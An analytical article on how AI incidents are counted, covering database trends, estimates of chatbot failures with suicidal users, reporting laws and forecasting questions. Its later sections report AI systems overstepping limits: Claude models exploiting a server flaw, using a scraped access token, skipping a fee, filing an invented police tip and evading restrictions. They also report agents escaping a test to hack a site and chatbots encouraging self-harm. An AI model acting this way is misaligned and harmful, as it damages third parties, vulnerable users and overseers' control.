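The types of AI system involved have also changed. Before 2023, automated cars, face recognition and content moderation were among the most common in the database. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving the other three combined. Cybernews attributed 179 of the 346 incidents it counted for 2025 to deepfakes, just over half.

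This is evidence against the simplest attention argument, that a general boom in AI news lifts all the counts together. It does not rule out a subtler version, in which journalists' attention moves between subjects. A biased hiring algorithm was a fresh story in 2019 and is a familiar one now, so fewer articles about discrimination may mean that newspaper editors have lost interest. The OECD also found that some themes in AIM took a growing share of coverage, some took a shrinking share, and others came and went.

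The categories also depend on how a language model classifies each incident. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, the source of the breakdown, uses one to read the reports behind each AIID record and assign a type. Booth describes the approach as not yet fully validated. A fabricated political video could count as misinformation or as malicious use, depending on whether the model detects an intent to deceive, so part of the fall in one category could correspond to a rise in the other. Five months after Booth's article, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) described a pilot study that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers to learn whether the models classify as consistently as people do.

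### Chatbots and self-harm in the databases

A breakdown by type still counts records. Finding out how much of a rise in records is a rise in harm requires counting one kind of harm in several ways. Mengesha and colleagues did this for conversations in which American users told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, called *relevant conversations* below. Their monitoring question was how many of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, were ones in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, called *failed conversations* below.

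| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 | ×6 |
| Of which individual cases | 2 | 6 | ×3 |
| Instances of harm in the matching AIID records | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | ×5,000–55,000 |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | ×9.6 |
| AIM cases without duplicates and composite narratives | 1 | 3 | ×3 |
| Instances of harm in those AIM cases | 1 | 4 | ×4 |
| Relevant conversations (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million | ×3 |
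| Failed conversations (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | ×1.7 |
| Share of relevant conversations that failed | 60% | 33% | ×0.55 |

The AIID rows come from the same kind of language-model search as the wrongful-arrest figures, and the researchers then read the matches themselves. Both 2024 records were individual cases. Of the 12 records for 2025, six were individual cases, three were safety tests in which researchers provoked bad replies from chatbots, and three were composite narratives.

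Two of those composite narratives account for almost all of the increase from 2 harms to as many as 110,025. One assessed chatbot personas on several platforms that seemed designed to promote harm. The other was a statement from OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The chatbot has not necessarily harmed those users, so the second figure measures distress more than harm. It is in the database only because OpenAI published it, and a company that released no such figure would have added no record and no victims.

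The researchers filtered the AIM website for American incidents involving chatbots or content generators that led to death, injury or psychological harm. Most of the 77 matches for 2025 were reports of actual self-harm, lawsuits that followed, or articles about chatbots' general tendency to respond badly.

The number of individual cases tripled in both databases, but from very low counts. If the true rate had been the same in both years, chance alone would still split AIID's eight cases at least as unevenly as two and six about 29 per cent of the time. The search tool that Mengesha and colleagues built does not name a trend when either year has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two. The researchers call these counts unrepresentative and use them mainly to check that they point in the same direction as their estimates.

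Matching also takes judgement. When four people sorted a sample of AIID records for a question about chatbots, the average kappa between pairs of them was 0.68, well short of perfect agreement. AIID has also added relevant records since then. Of the 148 it added from May to July 2026, Atherton grouped 11 under chatbots and the risks of self-harm, violence or damaged relationships, and at least eight of those concern events of 2024 or 2025. Repeating the search today could therefore give different totals for both years.

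### From weekly users to failed conversations

Hardly any failed conversation becomes news, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number from figures on chatbot use. Their calculation has five steps:

1. Take ChatGPT's weekly users, which numbered 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025, and fill in the months between with straight lines.
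2. Keep the 18 per cent or so who live in the United States.
3. Scale up to all chatbots with ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main services, which fell from about 75 to about 60 per cent. This gives 34 million American weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
4. Take 0.15 per cent of them as having a relevant conversation in any week. OpenAI reported this share in October 2025 for users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
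5. Apply a failure rate, based on OpenAI's tests of its own models. The researchers used 60 per cent up to July 2025, 20 per cent for August and September, and 8 per cent from October, as safer models replaced older ones.

In January 2024, for example, 0.15 per cent of 34 million users is 51,000 relevant conversations a week, or about 220,000 in the month. At a failure rate of 60 per cent, about 130,000 of them failed. The monthly figures add up to 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, of which 2.4 million failed, and 12 million in 2025, of which 4 million failed.

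Dividing failures by conversations gives the risk per conversation. It was 2.4 ÷ 4 = 0.60 in 2024 and 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33 in 2025, so the second year's risk was 0.33 ÷ 0.60 = 0.55 of the first year's. The paper prints this last step as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but 3 ÷ 1.7 is 1.76. The correct step divides the growth in failures (1.7) by the growth in use (3). The conclusion that risk per conversation fell by a little under half is correct.

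By Mengesha and colleagues' own inputs, the yearly total of failed conversations rose in 2025, but the monthly number fell between July and December. The inputs give roughly 600,000 failures in July, the last month at the 60 per cent failure rate. In December they give 1.6 million relevant conversations and a failure rate of 8 per cent, or just under 130,000 failures. That is about as many as in January 2024, when the chatbots had a seventh as many users. Around four fifths of the 2025 failures fall before August. Mengesha and colleagues warn that their method cannot detect this kind of pattern, because a comparison of two periods treats a spike followed by a fall as a steady change.

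### How much depends on OpenAI's figures

Nearly every step relies on numbers that OpenAI chose to publish about itself. The failure rates are the weakest of these. OpenAI presented some only as graphs or relative changes and gave none for models older than GPT-4o, so the 60 per cent for early 2024 is an assumption. The tests used conversations that OpenAI described as challenging, so applying their failure rates to every relevant conversation probably makes the estimates of 2.4 and 4 million too high. But models tend to respond worse in longer conversations, and the best-known cases often involved thousands of messages, which a short test would not reproduce.

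The researchers applied the 0.15 per cent figure, which dates from late 2025, to both years. People may have turned to chatbots for this kind of support less often in 2024. A survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite found that 32 per cent of American adults had used chatbots for health information by December 2025, twice as many as a year earlier. If the share of users with relevant conversations was also half as large in 2024, that year had 2 million such conversations and 1.2 million failures, and failures then rose 3.3-fold instead of 1.7-fold. The failure share would still be 60 per cent in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025, because the 2024 failures and conversations both halve, so this assumption changes the size of the rise but not the fall in risk per use.

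Extending OpenAI's results to its rivals could affect both the number of failures and the failure share. ChatGPT's share of use shrank over the two years, so an error about the other chatbots affects the 2025 estimates more than those for 2024. As of May 2026, Google had not published how many Gemini users have such conversations. If the rivals had kept failing 60 per cent of the time throughout 2025, there would have been about 5.2 million failures that year instead of 4 million, and the failure share would have been about 43 per cent instead of 33. Risk per use would still have fallen, though by much less.

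An average can also hide a rise in risk for one group. Most of the widely reported deaths involved teenagers, and many teenagers use companion apps, which play a character and tend to agree with the user. Character.AI, the largest of them, had 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025. OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT show little about how those apps respond. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analyzing teenagers and character platforms separately, which would require data that the companies have not released.

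The researchers rate their confidence as medium. Assuming that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, their classifier gave a 58.6 per cent probability to "mitigating" (more use and less harm per use), 31.6 per cent to "unclassifiable" and 9.8 per cent to "escalating". Before the method's deduction for uncertain trends, harm per conversation falls in about 82 per cent of the simulated draws. Under the same assumptions, the rise in the yearly number of failures is only slightly more certain, with about a 15 per cent chance that it did not happen.

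### Direction, size and risk per use

Every count in the table went up from 2024 to 2025. The databases and the usage estimates rely on mostly different evidence, so their agreement makes it likely that more conversations of this kind went wrong in 2025 as a whole, though perhaps not in its last months.

The size of the reported rise in chatbot-related self-harm depends on what is counted. Failed conversations rose 1.7-fold, individual cases threefold, AIID records sixfold and AIM entries almost tenfold, while the number of harms attached to AIID's records rose at least 5,000-fold. A newspaper could report any of these figures as the growth in self-harm and cite a respectable source. The 1.7-fold estimate comes closest to measuring the harm itself, but it would double if one uncertain input for 2024 were half as large.

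Estimates by Mengesha and colleagues suggest that each chatbot conversation became safer even as the total rose. They write that a "naive" reader of the total might conclude that chatbots are becoming riskier. The fall in risk per conversation matters most to a parent, while the larger total matters most to a crisis service planning its staff. Similarly, reported crashes involving automated cars nearly doubled while crashes per mile fell.

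These are the two harms for which the researchers had the best information on use, and they are a small part of the headline rise. Twelve of AIID's 362 incidents for 2025 would be about 3 per cent. Deepfakes make up around half, and for deepfake investment scams Mengesha and colleagues found no denominator good enough to classify the trend. A good denominator is unlikely to appear soon, because companies cannot report how often their products are used for fraud when nobody knows which product was used. Booth found that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. Atherton explained to him that when a scam circulates on Facebook, reporters name Meta but seldom learn which tool made the fake. For the category that has grown most, the evidence is not yet good enough to distinguish a rise in scams from a rise in stories about them.

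## What reporting laws count as one incident

Companies that must report their own failures can reveal events journalists would never hear of, so official totals may eventually measure AI harm better than news databases do. But officials will still have to decide what counts as one incident. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the developers of the most powerful models. The OECD has published a common reporting framework that governments can adopt. Two older systems have had longer to work out their rules: a US order on crashes of automated cars, and CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of software flaws.

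| | Who reports | Trigger | Can linked events share a report? | Public total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious harm | No rule | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Extreme harm or loss of control | No rule | Yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Much the same as California | No rule | Yearly reports from the new office |
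| OECD framework | Whoever a government or organisation chooses | An AI incident or hazard | Yes, as a series | None of its own |
| US crash order | Makers and operators of automated cars | A crash | No, one report per crash | Yes, report by report |
| CVE | Authorised organisations | A software flaw | Yes, if one repair fixes them all | Yes, flaw by flaw |

### The EU's serious incidents

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* applies to providers, the companies that put high-risk AI systems on the EU market. Software that screens job applicants is one example. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an incident or malfunction counts as serious if it causes one of four harms, whether directly or indirectly:

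- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died and two if it has disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider reports to the national regulator in each country where the incident occurred.

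If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 5,000 older applicants at 200 employers in four countries, the provider could count one malfunction, 200 incidents or 5,000 rights breaches. Even if it counts one malfunction, four national regulators each receive a report, and a European total that added those reports would show four incidents. According to the law firm Hunton, the European Commission's draft guidance includes misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour among possible incidents or malfunctions. A drop in accuracy can last for months and harm people a few at a time, so it is hard to say where one incident ends.

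The EU's medical device law lets a manufacturer send periodic summaries instead of individual reports when similar incidents involve the same device, the manufacturer has found the root cause, and the national authority agrees. The AI Act has no equivalent rule. It also leaves most harm from AI medical devices to the device law and requires Article 73 reports on them only for breaches of fundamental rights. An injury caused by a faulty AI diagnostic tool would therefore not count toward an Article 73 total.

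Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate reporting duty since August 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that they must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. If such a model causes harm inside a high-risk product, the model's developer and the product's provider may both have to report the same event to different authorities.

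Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to start them in December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably produce few reports before those dates. A chart starting in 2026 would show a steep rise once the rules took effect.

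The European Commission wants its approach to align with the OECD's reporting framework, a form with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. Shared fields would make it easier to compare countries, but the OECD defines an incident as an event or a series of events. Two countries could therefore use the same form for the hiring tool and still count it differently, one as a single incident and the other as 200.

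### California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to *frontier developers*, companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Both laws limit reports to *critical safety incidents*. In California there are four kinds:

- a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
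- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, that results in death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that the harm in the first kind must come "from a single incident". Suppose an AI agent attacks four companies' networks without human oversight and does $300 million of damage to each. If the attacks count as one incident, the damage totals $1.2 billion and the developer must report it, but if they count as four, none reaches the threshold. A developer can therefore avoid a report by counting one disaster as several incidents, although merging incidents is the usual way to lower an incident count.

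Thresholds this high also exclude events that most people would call serious. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not think the hack met SB 53's threshold. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If California lowers the threshold, its totals will rise for that reason alone.

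A State of California list of required reports gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first yearly summary of critical safety incidents. The section of the law on reporting, reproduced by the legal research service Counsel Stack, suggests several reasons to be careful with its totals:

- The summary covers incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed since the last summary, so a review backlog would move incidents into a later year.
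- The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.
- Developers may report incidents with smaller models but don't have to.
- If the state accepts a federal reporting rule as equivalent, developers can follow that rule instead, even if it sends nothing to California. The state's total could then fall while the number of incidents stayed the same.

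The law requires "anonymized and aggregated information" but does not specify whether to count reports, events or people. Outsiders can't do their own count because, as CalMatters (2025) reports, the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how to triage incident information among the choices California must make to implement the law.

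New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and exempts the reports from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The state office overseeing the reports has opened registration, and the attorney general has set up an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law, she announced that the office would publish yearly reports.

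Illinois has a similar law that takes effect in 2027, so a developer may have to report one event to three states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. If the states also gave each event a common number, they could avoid counting it three times.

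### Several reports of one crash

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The carmaker, the developer of the driving system and the operator each have a separate duty to report, so one collision can produce several reports. Companies also send updated versions as they learn more. The order solves the problem of duplicates with a number that identifies reports of the same crash.

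NHTSA publishes the reports in a file where each row has a report number, a version number and an incident number shared by all reports of one crash. To count crashes, a researcher keeps the latest version of each report and then one report per incident number. If a carmaker and an operator each report a crash and later update their reports once, the file has four rows for one crash. NHTSA links the reports but does not delete any, so others can check the links.

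In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold. Companies no longer have to report an automated car's crash if the only result was property damage of less than about $1,000. The recorded total still rose by 90 per cent in 2025, because the cars drove many more miles. How much it would have risen under the old rule depends on the share of crashes that the new threshold excluded:

| Share of crashes excluded from mid-June | 2025 total under the old rule | Rise since 2024 |
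|---|---|---|
| None | 1,021 | 90% |
| A quarter | about 1,180 | 120% |
| Half | about 1,400 | 160% |

These estimates assume that crashes were spread evenly over the year. The regulator did not publish a count of the same months under both rules, so nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest. A series break can go unnoticed when the total rises as well as when it falls, because readers who expect a rise have no reason to look for a break.

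### One number per software flaw

The CVE programme counts causes instead of events. It assigns numbers to flaws, and its main test for whether two flaws need separate numbers is whether a developer can fix one without fixing the other. Flaws that can only be fixed together share a number.

In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free component that thousands of products used to record events. Attackers could use the flaw to take over servers. The CVE programme gave it a single number, CVE-2021-44228, because it was in the shared component. The first repair was incomplete, and the remaining flaw got a second number because it needed its own repair. If two organisations number the same flaw, the programme rejects one of the numbers and refers readers to the other.

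Even with a written test, totals rose as more organisations joined. About two dozen organisations could assign numbers in early 2016, and more than 400 could by 2024. New entries rose from about 6,400 in 2016 to 14,600 in 2017 and about 40,000 in 2024. Part of the growth came from more people looking for flaws in more software, but software can hardly have become more than twice as faulty between 2016 and 2017. In February 2024, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began assigning numbers to almost any bug fix that might affect security, which added thousands of entries that year.

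The same could happen with the American AI laws even if no legislature changes them. Their threshold of 10^26 operations is fixed, but developers use more computing power every year, so more companies will pass it and have to report.

### Claude on real websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, an October 2026 report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates how much these rules differ. It sorts the unintended actions into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade a limit on a web tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

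Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of test runs in which they occurred. A count therefore has to start from the cases that Anthropic described. Rijo's article, Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and a Korean-language summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, mention at least six:

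- One model exploited a flaw on a university's server to run a calculation.
- Another sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.
- A model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first.
- A model took an access token from the settings file of a local government's map site and used it to query the server.
- A model queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.
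- Several models used link shorteners to get around a limit on the length of web addresses.

| Rule | Incidents |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably 0 |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Probably 0 |
| One per root cause, as in CVE | 1 to 4 |
| One per event, as AIID's editors count | 1 to 6 |
| OECD framework | 1 or more |
| One per contact with an outside system, as in the crash order | At least 6 |
| One per test run | Unknown |

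The legal totals are probably zero because nobody was killed or injured and no case involved large losses. The link shortener cases come closest to California's fourth kind of incident, since the models evaded a limit their developer had set. But SB 53 also requires deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than those it had reported in the summer.

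AIID's editors could well record the police tip as a near harm, because their test is whether something outside the AI system prevented the damage. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The editors could treat the other cases as separate events or, since one company ran all the models, put everything in one record, as they did with the three events at Epoch AI.

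When incidents are counted by cause, the total depends on what counts as one repair. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. If one improvement in training would fix persistence, there was one cause, but if each category needs its own fix, there were four. The CVE test works better for ordinary software, where a developer can read the code to see whether two flaws share a cause. With a trained model, Anthropic may not learn whether one change fixes all four categories until it has tried.

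Counting each test run separately would give the largest total. According to Park, Anthropic runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times, because models perform differently each time. In an earlier cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) treats these as one incident. If the institute had run the test 430 times, about 90 runs would have included such actions, and Anthropic could still have called them one incident. The share of runs affected, 21 per cent, would have stayed about the same and is more informative than either total.

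The total also depends on how hard a company searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, records of what its models did in tests, that found three incidents. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no more of similar severity. One of the four incidents consisted of four separate runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A developer that kept no transcripts could have reported zero incidents.

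### Which unit suits which purpose

| Purpose | Unit | In the October case |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating what happened | One event | The police tip, with the transcript and the website's records |
| Fixing the fault | One root cause | Persistence, or each of the four categories |
| Setting priorities | People harmed | None known |
| Judging a policy | Harm per use | Share of runs that broke a restriction, before and after a new safeguard |

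How a law counts incidents affects how people respond to them. Investigators who receive one summary of 40 suicides linked to a chatbot can't tell from it what went wrong in each conversation. Engineers who receive 40 reports may fix each problem separately and miss a shared cause. A health ministry that ranks risks by number of events would give 40 suicides no more weight than 40 fake legal citations.

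Rates matter most for judging policies because a safety rule can work while total incidents rise, as with automated cars. Rates are also the hardest figures to obtain, and none of the AI laws in the table requires developers to report the amount of use with an incident. Regulators could add that requirement. A developer that knows how many of its users had a certain kind of conversation could report that number along with the failures, which would remove much of the guesswork from estimates of chatbot-related self-harm.

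There is still a good case for one simple count, such as one incident per separate event above a plain threshold. Legislators and journalists will quote a single number whatever statisticians recommend, so it's better to base that number on a fixed rule. A simple rule also takes less staff time and leaves companies less room to choose whichever unit makes them look good. But it gives a minor injury the same weight as a mass poisoning.

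Regulators could keep a simple count without losing the other units by requiring a report for each event, with fields for the number of people harmed, the suspected cause and any related reports. The published total would be the number of events, and researchers could group the same reports by cause or add up the victims. Outsiders can't see the reports filed under California's law, so they would need the state to publish those fields in its summary.

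### When companies decide what to merge

The company that files the report also decides, at least at first, whether 40 failures are 40 incidents or one continuing problem. Counting them as one looks better to customers and investors, takes less work and gives lawyers fewer documents to use in court. Under the RAISE Act, the choice could also affect fines. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). For a company that fails to report ten similar incidents, the maximum could be $28 million if the state treats them as ten violations and $1 million if it treats them as one.

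There are sometimes good reasons to merge reports. If a faulty update gives thousands of users the same dangerous advice, thousands of identical reports would overwhelm the regulator and slow down the response. CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, had this problem in early 2024, when the US agency that analyses new entries fell far behind and left thousands of flaws unassessed. A company could also hide a serious failure by filing hundreds of trivial ones alongside it.

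The medical device rule is a reasonable compromise, because the company may summarise similar incidents only after it has found the cause and the regulator has agreed. For AI, such a summary should also give the number of events and people it covers, so that one report covering 40 events adds as much to a total as 40 separate reports. An inspector could then compare a sample of the summaries with the company's logs. For failures that leave no trace in the logs, such as a fraud committed with a voice-cloning tool, the inspector would have to rely on complaints from victims.

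## What forecasters should predict

A forecast of the number of AI incidents is partly a forecast of how editors, software and companies will behave. Suppose that next year people use AI 40 per cent more, harm per use falls by 20 per cent, the share of harms that reach a database grows by a fifth, and the number of records per harm grows by a tenth. Harm then rises by 12 per cent and the recorded total by 48 per cent, so a correct forecast of the growth in harm would be far too low as a forecast of the growth in the total.

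Those who run AI incident databases expect them to change. The AI Incident Database's maintainers tell users that they "should not treat the AIID as a static data product". The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and reports from the public to AIM, which now relies on news. Each addition would probably raise AIM's total, whether or not harm increased.

### Existing questions and models

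Forecasting accidents is routine in other safety-critical fields, but Sidhu and colleagues describe the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage. Few public forecasting questions depend on a database's total. The clearest example is Good Judgment's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), which the drug company Roche sponsored. Forecasters had to predict how many incidents and hazards AIM would show for the healthcare, drugs and biotechnology industries from February to May 2026. AIM showed 59 for the same months in 2024 and 103 in 2025.

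| Answer | Crowd forecast on the opening day |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 75 | 0% |
| 75–104 | 7% |
| 105–134 | 72.5% |
| 135–164 | 18.5% |
| 165 or more | 2% |

Repeating the previous year's growth would have given 180, so the crowd expected a sharp slowdown. The question specifies the source, the filter and the months to add up. It sets no date for reading the chart, except that data for May must be available, and no rule for what happens if the OECD changes its method. If the OECD had replaced its software in April, the four-month total would have combined counts made under two different rules.

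Most other questions are about whether harm will pass a threshold. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, counts only events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage in 2021 dollars. At one point 136 forecasters put the chance of such an event at 80 per cent.

Thresholds avoid the need to add up small events, but they create arguments about what AI caused. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, on a site where people bet play money, excludes cases in which people merely use AI as a tool. The market's creator planned to cancel the bet if a case fell between AI causing the losses and people using it as a tool. The creator would count an attack by terrorists who used ChatGPT to build a bomb if ChatGPT had invented a much more powerful type of bomb, but not if it had repeated what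 a manual says. To apply that rule, a court or an expert would have to establish what the terrorists could have done without ChatGPT.

Dates cause disputes too. Another market on Manifold asks whether an out-of-control AI system will cause more than $100 million of damage in 2026. A trader asked whether an event from before the market opened would count if it came to light later, and the creator said yes. But the incident must be publicly documented by 31 December 2026, so a disaster in December that a company first reveals in January would not count. The market lists the AIID among its sources, although the AIID's editors do not verify damages.

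Published models are also scarce. Abraham and colleagues fitted three standard models to one monthly series of deepfake incidents, after correcting it for late reports, and projected the next 12 months:

| Model | Incidents per month | 95% range | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 8.8 | 5–12 | Levels off |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12–21 | Keeps rising |
| Gaussian process regression | 2.6 | 0–6 | Past its peak |

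Over a year, these come to about 106, 197 and 31 incidents. The highest and lowest ranges do not overlap, because each is calculated as if its model were right. The central estimate was the average, 9.3 a month, but the disagreement between the models is more informative than the average.

### Projecting the total for 2026

The simplest forecast repeats last year's growth. Stanford's AI Index gives 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, so the projection for 2026 is

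362 × (362 ÷ 233) ≈ 562

If incidents increase by the same number as before, instead of the same percentage, the forecast is 491. Using the July 2026 totals, after editors had added late records, raises the forecast to between about 660 and 770.

Judging by the incident numbers on its site, the AI Incident Database added about 500 records between the start of the year and mid-November. At the recent pace, it would add roughly 590 for the full year. That is close to 562, but many of these records concern older events. For example, Incident 1824, created in November, covers the Taiwanese romance scam, which began in 2022.

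In Atherton's roundup for May to July, 47 of the first 119 records with a date concern events from before 2026, which leaves about 60 per cent about 2026. If that share holds for all the year's records, the database will have about 350 incidents for 2026 at year end. The share should rise during the year, and if it has been 90 per cent since August, the total will be about 430. The naive projection is therefore roughly right for records created in 2026 but much too high for incidents dated 2026.

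Several choices could move the 2026 total by a large amount. The table starts from a total of about 400:

| Choice | Rough effect on the total |
|---|---|
| Count by creation date instead of incident date | +160 to +240 |
| Take the snapshot a year later, if the total grows as the 2023 total did | +80 |
| Editors create 60 records a month all year instead of 49 | Up to +130 |
| Editors treat similar court filings with invented citations as variants | −30 |
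| Editors skip searches of old cases like the one in Kosovo | −10 |

If incidents had grown from 362 by 50 per cent instead of 20 per cent, the total would be about 110 higher, a smaller difference than the first choice alone makes.

The same projection is also too high for a narrower database. AI Hacking Incidents (2026), which tracks cyberattacks in which attackers reportedly used AI, lists 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. If the count grew at the 2025 rate again, it would reach 237 in 2026, but the pace so far suggests about 200, not counting late reports. Of the tracker's 289 attacks, 201 were each reported by only one independent publisher, so a few security firms' decisions about what to publish could shift the count considerably.

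### Why incident counts vary so much

A forecaster also has to say how uncertain the total is. The usual starting point for counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently at a known rate. Its variance equals its mean, so if the expected total is 400, the standard deviation is √400 = 20, and 95 per cent of outcomes should fall between about 361 and 439.

AI incidents are not independent of one another. A widely reported suicide linked to a chatbot can lead other families to recognise what happened to them, lawyers to file similar claims and journalists to look for more cases. One careless update can also harm many people in the same week. Suppose that 200 of the 400 expected records come from isolated events and the rest from 20 scandals with ten records each. If both happen at random, the variance is 200 + 20 × 10² = 2,200, and the standard deviation is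 about 47.

The negative binomial distribution allows for this extra spread:

variance = μ + φμ²

where φ measures how much the underlying rate itself varies. A φ of 0.02 means that the rate typically differs from its expected value by √0.02, or about 14 per cent. With a mean of 400, the variance is 400 + 0.02 × 160,000 = 3,600 and the standard deviation is 60. The 95 per cent range becomes about 290 to 520. A total of 450 or more, which has a chance of less than 1 per cent under the Poisson model, now has a chance of about 20 per cent.

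The same arithmetic applies to Roche's question. If forecasters had known that the expected count was exactly 120, the range of 105 to 134 would have had a probability of 83 per cent under the Poisson model and 54 per cent with a φ of 0.02. The crowd, which did not know the expected count, gave it 72.5 per cent.

Real counts can vary much more than this. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs an observatory for cases in which AI escapes its users' control. It recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to the Chinese news site Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). If the true rate had been the same in both months, a Poisson model would predict a typical gap of about 22, but the actual gap was 148. Two months of data are too few to tell whether the cause was a lasting rise, a burst of linked events or a change in reporting.

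A small team of editors can instead make a count too smooth. Atherton's quarterly batches from August 2025 to April 2026 had 101, 108 and 109 records, although random arrivals at that rate would typically vary by about 10 either way. A team working at full capacity would produce this pattern, but three batches are too few to prove that this was the cause. The next batch had 148 records, so a forecast based on the steadiness of the first three would have been badly wrong.

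A single disclosure could overwhelm any of these models. In September 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, by the AI critic Marcus (2026), relayed an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, most with no known harm. *Les incidents impliquant des IA se comptent en dizaines de milliers* (Saillofest, 2026) says the true scale is still unknown. Under the AIID's rules, such a disclosure might add one record, a few or none. A database that listed every case could gain more entries than the roughly 19,565 that AIM had collected in total by early December.

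### Writing a question that others can resolve

A well-made question settles these choices before anyone makes a forecast. The following one could open now:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | How many incidents dated 2027 will the AI Incident Database contain on 31 March 2028? |
| Source | The first complete copy of the database that its operators publish on or after 31 March 2028. The resolver, the person who decides the outcome, keeps a public copy of the file. |
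| Unit | One incident ID. Reports and issues do not count. |
| Rule version | Version 2 of the editors' guide, from October 2026. |
| Date window | Incident dates from 1 January to 31 December 2027. Records without an incident date do not count. |
| Duplicates | If the editors have merged two IDs by the snapshot date, they count as one. The resolver merges nothing further. A campaign and an event within it both count if each has its own ID. |
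| Variants | Variants do not count unless the editors have given them their own incident IDs. |
| If the rules change | If a new guide changes the tests for an incident, a variant or a merger, the resolver uses the editors' count under Version 2. If they publish no such count by 30 June 2028, the resolver cancels the question. |
| If the data are missing | The resolver uses the 2027 total in the AI Index. If Stanford has not published one by 30 June 2028, the resolver cancels the question. |
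| Answers | Fewer than 400; 400–499; 500–599; 600–749; 750 or more. |

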